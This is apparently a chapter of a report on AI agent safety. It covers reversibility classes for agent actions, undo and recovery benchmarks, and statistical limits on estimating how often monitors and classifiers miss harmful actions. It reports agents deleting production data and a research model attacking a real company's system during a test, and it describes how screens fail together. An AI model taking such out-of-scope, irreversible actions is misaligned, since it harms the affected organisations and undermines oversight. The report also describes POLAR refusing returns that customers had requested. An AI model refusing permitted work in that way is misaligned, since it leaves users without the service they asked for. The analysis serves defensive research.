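Chen's examples include payments, emails and form submissions, so the Philadelphia tip would have counted. An agent's private reasoning does not count. The definition depends on what the contract names. Suppose an agent opens a folder to the public and closes it a minute later. If the contract names only the folder's access settings, then under the definition the agent has undone the whole change without loss, even though a stranger may have copied the files. For that disclosure to count, someone has to think of it and write it into the contract.

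### How circumstances change the class

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

A deletion therefore belongs in R1 only while the agent can restore the data from a backup. The agent must also be unable to delete that backup. Otherwise, one bad command can remove both copies, as PocketOS believed had happened to its data. By these definitions, the PocketOS deletion was R3, because only Railway could recover the data. For the first day, nobody at PocketOS could have known whether it was R3 or R4.

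Waghmare and Sufi tested some recovery methods on small artificial cases. They closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts, then reopened them with the browser's command for reopening a closed tab. This restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from an editor that supports formatting. In Git, undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) normally restored everything they measured, but if the agent had made the commit partway through merging two versions of the code, the undo lost the record of the merge.

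A label attached to a tool's name is therefore a guess about typical circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier can also apply rules about a call's arguments, and it assigns R4 to unrecognised tools. A company can lower some changes to R1 by saving the earlier state before each call. The classifier requires confirmation that the state was saved but does not check that the copy is complete.

### Testing the labels

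The labels come from a registry of 536 tools, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with AI assistance. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are labeled R4 and only 31 are labeled R1.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a class. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable, Sufi rated one as R1 and put the other 30 in higher classes. The default gate requires approval from R2 upwards, so those 30 tools would need approval under Sufi's ratings but not under the registry's. The 51% match rate suggests that the definitions leave a lot to judgement, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen a change. It doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi was the only reviewer and had seen the AI's suggestions.

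Many tools already have simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the classes in the registry. The labels cannot express compensation. A system that relied on them would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry, and require it for 41 that do not.

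The researchers also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. In the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Sorting by reversibility therefore would not have reduced the number of approvals. This is unsurprising if few of the agent's changes were exactly reversible, as was the case in the registry.

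The gate did better than the simple rule on attacks. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have required confirmation for all 29 of these actions, and the simple rule for only 18. The difference comes from how the gate treats web requests. Once an agent has read any data, a request to an address outside an approved list counts as R4, because the address itself can carry the data to a stranger.

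### How POLAR scores a sequence

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that searches for a way to undo an action before allowing it. For each tool that changes something, a person first records how to undo the change and a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for their confidence in that record. A program then gives each undo step a score.

| Tier | How the change could be undone | Score |
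|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for it at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | Not at all, because it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | Not at all, because it reaches someone or something outside | 0 |

The program works backwards from the last proposed call and looks for a step to undo each call. The sequence's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, and the screen refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. If several undo sequences pass, it picks the one with the smallest total loss.

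Suppose an airline's agent proposes three changes to a booking:

1. It adds a note, which it can delete again. With a weight of 1, the score is 1.00.
2. It adds a bag, which it can remove until check-in closes. With a weight of 0.99, the score is 0.99.
3. It moves the passenger to a later flight, and moving back would cost a fee. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

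The lowest score is 0.855, so the screen allows the sequence. If check-in has already closed, the second step scores 0 and the screen blocks the sequence. It also blocks the sequence if the agent adds a fourth step that emails the passenger a voucher, because emails are in T5.

Taking the lowest score ignores the number of steps. A sequence of ten flight changes like the third step would also score 0.855. If that figure were the chance of undoing each change, and the chances were independent, the agent would be able to undo all ten only 21% of the time. Kang and colleagues do not present the score as a probability, but a developer who treats it as a measure of risk will underestimate how risky long sequences are.

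The researchers tested POLAR with six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that POLAR refused returns and exchanges, which can't be undone, even though customers had asked for them.

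The gains may also come from refusing actions in general. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only T1 reversals. No airline tool had one, so this version refused nearly every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues never ran the undo sequences to check that they worked, and nobody judged which of the 1,745 refused actions would have done harm.

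### Whether models can judge reversibility

Neither study measured how often a language model judges reversibility correctly, because both systems apply labels from a prepared list. The nearest evidence comes from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests the broader question of whether agents recognise when they should not act, including cases where they discover the reason only by using their tools. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 59.5% accuracy on paired tasks, and 13 scored below 50%. In one type of failure, the agent takes an irreversible action and acknowledges the problem afterwards.

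A model that recognises an action as irreversible may still not ask before taking it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a small model had instructions to get confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Before extra training, it still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks.

### When reading closes off an option

Reading is usually classed as harmless, but some reads have consequences. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses puzzles about time travel to test whether models notice such consequences. In the puzzles, an agent may read some records and then go back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true.

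In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that had a 70% chance of being left behind. The agent can go back to before the van left and load the head. It must also read a notice that says which gate the troupe should go to. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. If the agent sees the head in the photo, it can no longer change where the head was. An agent that reads only the notice succeeds every time, while one that also looks at the photo first succeeds 30% of the time.

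Across 30 such puzzles, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, so the puzzles were not too hard for them. A one-sentence reminder in the rules cut these three models' harmful reads by between a third and a half. Attaching the reminder to every record cut their rates to 1–6%, and they still read the records they needed. Neither reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

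Zhang suggests that warnings may likewise work better in each tool's description than in an agent's general instructions, but did not test this. The downside of reading is much plainer in the puzzles than in most real systems, so agents may overlook it more often in ordinary work.

### Making actions reversible

Developers can often change a system so that an irreversible action becomes a reversible one, or happens later.

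| Method | How it works | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The program reports what a command would do, without doing it | Changes between the preview and the real run |
| Staging | The agent works on a separate copy, and a person publishes the result | Credentials in the copy that also work on the real system |
| Delayed commitment | The system waits for a set time before carrying out the action | Mistakes that nobody notices during the wait |
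| Checkpoint | The system saves its state and can return to it | Messages, payments and other companies' systems |
| Compensating steps | Each step has a prepared counter-step | Fees, lost time and steps that have no counter-step |

Chen's insurance scheme assigns each risky action a safe default with the same purpose. The agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, prepares a payment for approval instead of making it, and records a proposal to delete a database table instead of deleting it. The contract has to fix these defaults in advance, because otherwise the agent's operator could choose a riskier default to make the action look safer by comparison.

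An agent can also do the reversible work first. When planning an event, for example, it can search for venues, draft the budget and write the invitations before it sends or pays for anything. If the user changes the plan before then, the agent only has to revise drafts. Zhai and colleagues point out that better planning cannot unsend an email, so developers have to reduce the harm from irreversible steps by changing the tools or postponing those steps.

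If a developer restores an agent to a checkpoint from before it made a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

In 1987, database researchers proposed compensating steps for long jobs that cannot be completed all at once, and called such a job a *saga*. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no rental car is available, it cancels the hotel, then the flight, and the traveller pays any cancellation fees. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to groups of language-model agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it generates the compensating steps while planning the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. A missing or mistaken compensating step may therefore go unnoticed until it is needed.

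### Measured recovery and its cost

Waghmare and Sufi's classes assume that each call succeeds as requested. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a call fails. In the main experiment, a remote system carries out a change, such as a payment, but the agent never receives confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53.3% of all runs with this fault produced a duplicate effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did worse, recovering 21.5% of the time with simple retries.

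One remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the remote system recognise and ignore a repeated request. For Gemini and GLM, adding keys raised recovery to only 33.2%, because few of the remote systems checked them. When the researchers made every system check them, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates.

For four of the twelve tasks, they also varied the moment of the failure.

| Method | Recovery, failure before the change | Recovery, failure partway through | Recovery, failure after the change |
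|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Failures partway through were the hardest to repair. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could look up whether a new cloud service existed. In another, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it.

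Despite its name, UndoBench measures whether an agent finishes a job without duplicates, not whether it can undo its actions. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because an agent cannot save and restore another company's cloud or payment system. They also left out compensating steps because the tasks came with none prepared.

Zhai and colleagues measured the overhead of compensation. In their simulated tasks, the user changes the instructions partway through, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes that step and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work.

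With the model DeepSeek-V3, the selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A language model rated the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference too small to show which method did better. The difference in discarded steps is partly due to the test's design, because the user always changed the instructions immediately after the step they contradicted, so there was usually only one step to discard. The selective method also processed more tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for a full restart. An agent that had the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the late change.

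### When undoing comes too late or does harm

A backup can restore a deleted file, but it cannot make a leaked file secret again. A company can compensate for some leaks, for example by replacing a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but it cannot replace a patient's leaked diagnosis.

Other people may also act before the reversal. In Anthropic's security test, deleting the malicious package from the public repository would not have removed it from the fifteen systems that had already installed it. Even when the reversal works, it can destroy what others have done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then changed the file again on behalf of a colleague. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. In a similar test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone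 had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after check would have reported success.

A safer method restores the old copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. Another merges the versions. Merging removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

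The time limit has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake. Two days were enough at PocketOS, whose customers noticed the loss the next morning, but would be too short for a table that the company reads only when it sends its monthly invoices. Anthropic took even longer, 72 days, to find the Philadelphia tip. A developer can set the limit by asking how long the data could be missing before someone needs it.

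Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a storage system keeps the last ten earlier versions of each file. An agent can undo any single save by restoring the version before it, but its eleventh save permanently deletes the original. A screen that checks each save separately will class all eleven as reversible. To prevent the loss, it would have to protect the original or count how many versions remain.

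Chen proves that when harm grows with a measurable total, an agent cannot reduce a charge based on the running total by splitting an action into smaller ones. If Φ(*E*) is the charge for a total exposure of *E*, the charge for each action is Φ(total after) − Φ(total before). When these charges are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and initial charges. If Φ(*E*) = (*E*/1,000)², the support agent that copied 40,000 customer records in 400 exports of 100 is charged 0.01 for the first export and 7.99 for the last. The 400 charges add up to 1,600, the same as the charge for one export of all 40,000 records. With a budget of 100, the agent would have to stop at 10,000 records.

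The proof covers only actions that share a running total. An agent could start again from zero by opening a new session or using another account, unless the contract counts sessions and accounts together. The total must also measure whatever determines the harm. For example, counting records would not reveal that the first 100 belonged to people in a witness protection programme.

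## Measuring what a screen misses

Nobody can write down every fact that makes one customer record more dangerous to leak than another, so some harmful actions will get past even a careful screen. The people who run the screen need to know how many, but they cannot find out by counting blocked actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's own test. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so Gusto's figure could be the same even if every block were a false alarm.

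### How far chance can move a miss rate

In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. This fits 9 misses, since 9/52 is 17.3%. Another 52 actions of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different count. A *95% confidence interval* shows how much this matters. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One such method, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible true rate *p* for which

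|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, and the observed rate should fall within this margin of the true rate *p* about 95% of the time. With 9 misses in 52 cases, auto mode might miss anywhere from 9.4% to 29.7% of overeager actions.

Even this interval is approximate, because Anthropic published only percentages. It reported a miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage alone, but no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that figure (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). The company may have averaged several runs of the classifier or given some cases more weight.

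| Anthropic's test of auto mode | Published rate | Cases | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overeager actions missed | 17% | 52 | 9–30% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 5.7% | 1,000 | 4.4–7.3% |
| Harmless calls blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 | 0.3–0.5% |

Estimating the first rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 overeager actions. These are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

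The interval accounts only for chance in sampling cases of the same kind. On the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it examined, far above 30%. The interval also doesn't account for overeager actions that nobody noticed. If there were one unnoticed action for every action in the test set, and the classifier missed half of the unnoticed ones, its overall miss rate would be about 34%.

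A single run is a very small sample of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an internal research model that broke into a real company's system during a test and stopped once it realised the company was real. It was the newest of the three models involved and the only one to do this. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against firm conclusions. When researchers later restarted the model from points within the same run, it continued the attack in most attempts, so Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been luck.

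### When a test finds no failures

A test in which nothing goes wrong also leaves a range of possible rates. If each action has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability that *n* independent actions all cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

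*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions without causing harm, the upper bound on *p* is about 0.03%, or 300 harms per million actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions per run would have about a 9% chance of causing harm in each run.

The actions in a test are often not independent. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again, so the 720 attempts may give little more information than 72 independent ones, for which the bound is about 4%. The attacks were also designed to work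 against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results, so neither bound applies to an attacker who designs attacks against the model in use.

An agent's own actions are linked in a similar way. Suppose the 10,000 harmless actions came from 100 runs of 100 actions each. If one early decision largely determines the rest of a run, the developer has only about 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is 3% per run.

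### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aircraft engineers need failure rates far below anything in these examples. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that must have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

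Engineers can also fix each bug as they find it and use the trend to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

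Testing is much quicker for a system that makes few decisions. According to Butler and Finelli, testers could confirm the same failure rate in 16 days if the system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Some agents act this rarely, such as one that closes a company's accounts each month, and a developer could run such an agent through thousands of simulated month-ends. But testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the test.

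Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a tester begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then runs the system for *t₀* hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 10 failure-free hours is 99%, but the probability of another 1,000 is 50%. To be confident about the next million hours, the tester needs either far more than a million hours of testing or strong reasons to trust the system before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that evidence from a system's structure and from good engineering practice helps, but is not enough to justify that confidence.

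These arguments concern extremely low rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a company that only follows a safety standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

Many safety targets for agents are modest enough to test. To show that an agent causes harm less than once in a million actions, a developer needs about three million independent harmless actions, which a popular coding agent could probably produce quickly. Establishing that all three million were harmless is harder. The result would also apply only to that model, with those tools and that mix of users. The developer might replace the model before reviewers finished checking the actions.

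### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A miss rate treats all failures alike, but a developer also needs to know whether the next one is likely to be something new. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for questions like this, which Good published in 1953:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

In this invented example, a company has recorded 50 harmful actions by its agents. They include 18 messages to the wrong recipient, 12 duplicate payments, 8 deletions of files still in use and 4 leaks of customer details. The other 8 are each the only one of their kind. Dividing these 8 by the 50 recorded actions gives the *Good–Turing estimate*, a 16% chance that the next harmful action will be of a new kind.

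A record drawn at random from the 50 has a 16% chance of being one of the 8 single cases, which resemble none of the other records. If the next incident comes from the same source as these 50, it should have about the same chance of being unlike any of them.

A developer who has just learned of the Philadelphia tip can use this estimate to judge how many new kinds of failure remain. New kinds are probably rare if most kinds in the records have occurred many times, but more are likely if most have occurred only once. The estimate does not show what the next kind will be or how much damage it will do.

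It also assumes that incidents are independent and come from a mix that does not change. Agents break both assumptions:

- A new model or tool changes which failures are possible.
- The company repairs the kinds it knows about, so new kinds make up a larger share of the failures that remain.
- Copies of a model make the same mistake together, so one cause can fill the records with a dozen similar cases and make the estimate too low.
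- Attackers look for whatever the screen does not yet catch.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the cases. It would be 100% if the company counted each of the 50 incidents as its own kind, and zero if it used only "wrong recipient" and "other". Anthropic groups the unintended actions in its October report into four categories, but outsiders cannot calculate an estimate without the number of cases in each.

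Developers can forecast a rare behaviour if they can name it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to respond to each test query in a particular unwanted way. This can reveal a risk of 1 in 10,000, which running the query once would almost never show. From the riskiest queries, they extrapolate how the highest risk grows with the number of queries. The method could predict when behaviours such as helping to make dangerous chemicals would emerge, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

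These forecasts rely on the later queries resembling the test queries. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how often an agent will try to delete a database, but not to forecast something as unexpected as the police tip.

### When two screens miss the same actions

A company that is unhappy with one screen can add another. But multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the screens' errors are independent. The same is true of copies of a model that check one another's work.

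Different screens tend to make errors on the same cases because some cases are hard for every screen. In this invented example, one harmful action in ten follows from an ambiguous request.

| Type of request | Share of harmful actions | Missed by each screen | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 12.5% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the two screens' overall rates predicts that 1.6% will get past both, but the true figure is four times as high, even though the screens' errors are independent within each type of request.

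John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem in ordinary software. According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson's experiment ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli also explain why a longer test may not expose the problem. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would most likely show no joint failure.

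Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers can be used to check whether people and auto mode make independent errors. The testers approved 910 of the dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 116. If their errors were independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 1,053 cases were independent, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

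Screens that use different information may have fewer errors in common. Auto mode's classifier judges actions without access to the agent's reasoning, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad plan behind actions that look harmless. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary.

The company later tried several screens on the three security-test incidents it had disclosed in July. It found that auto mode would have blocked two, and that the cybersecurity classifiers built for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident. Three cases are far too few to estimate a screen's miss rate, because a screen that misses 63% of such incidents still has a 5% chance of catching three in a row.

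### Retesting a repaired screen

Developers can usually adjust a screen to catch the missed cases they have studied. To find out whether the change helps with other cases, they need to test it on *held-out* cases, which nobody used in making the change. Anthropic and Apollo Research did this in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, then gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, with advice on how to stop them. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks it had never shared.

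The repaired classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, counting shared and held-out attacks together. Anthropic does not give the rate for held-out attacks alone, which would better indicate how often the classifier misses new attacks.

It does not give the number of attacks either. With 100 held-out attacks and a starting miss rate of 12%, the repairedscreen would have caught about six more attacks and missed about two that were caught before. That could easily be chance, since Yang and colleagues found that a checker's verdicts on the same actions varied from one round to the next. With 1,000 attacks, the same percentages would mean about 60 newly caught and 18 newly missed, which would be strong evidence of improvement.

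A held-out set loses its value once developers use its results to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 52 actions. If every version has a true miss rate of 17% and their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will miss about 8% on average, through luck alone. The team should therefore test the chosen version again on cases it didn't use to make the choice.

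New cases also have to differ from the old ones in relevant ways. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier pre-release tests did not cover situations like its security-test incidents. None had combined signs that the setting was real with signs that it was simulated, in an exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Anthropic now includes such situations in the tests it runs before releasing a model, but it thinks other gaps probably remain.

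### Harm that people discover late

All these estimates depend on someone noticing the harm. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip. Anyone who calculated the test's failure rate in August would have counted that run as harmless.

The rule of three can account for harms that reviewers miss. If reviewers discover only a fraction *d* of harms, the upper bound on the harm rate after *n* independent actions with no known harm becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With 10,000 such actions, the bound is 0.03% if reviewers find every harm, but 0.3%, or 3,000 harms per million actions, if they find one in ten.

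Recent periods also look safer than they were. Suppose a company usually discovers half of its agents' harmful actions within 30 days and 90% within 90 days. If it knows of five harmful actions from a month ago, the true number is probably closer to ten. A company can make this correction only if it records when each harm occurred and when someone found it. Harms that nobody ever discovers are missing from these records, so the corrected figure may still be too low.

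Anthropic's security-test incidents also went unnoticed for months. The company began looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Finding them took only a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

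The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent that searched for tests with possible internet access had overlooked one set of transcripts. The incident was therefore not among the 141,006 runs selected for review, and reading those runs more carefully would not have revealed it. The company's staff came across the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

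Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests, because a search that misses about half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also known in advance, so the people who designed the search knew what to look for.

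A company can use two independent searches to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. If one team finds 20 harmful actions, a second team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's cases. It has therefore probably found about half of all cases, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25 different cases, so about five remain. If some harms are hard for both teams to find, the estimate will be too low. The method would not work on Anthropic's two searches, because the first search's findings were already known when the second began.

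A company can also check a random sample of the transcripts that its first scan did not flag. Anthropic's search left about 472 million unflagged. If reviewers read 10,000 of these and found no incident, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 140,000, could still contain one. To bring that upper bound below 100, they would have to read about 14 million transcripts without finding or overlooking an incident.
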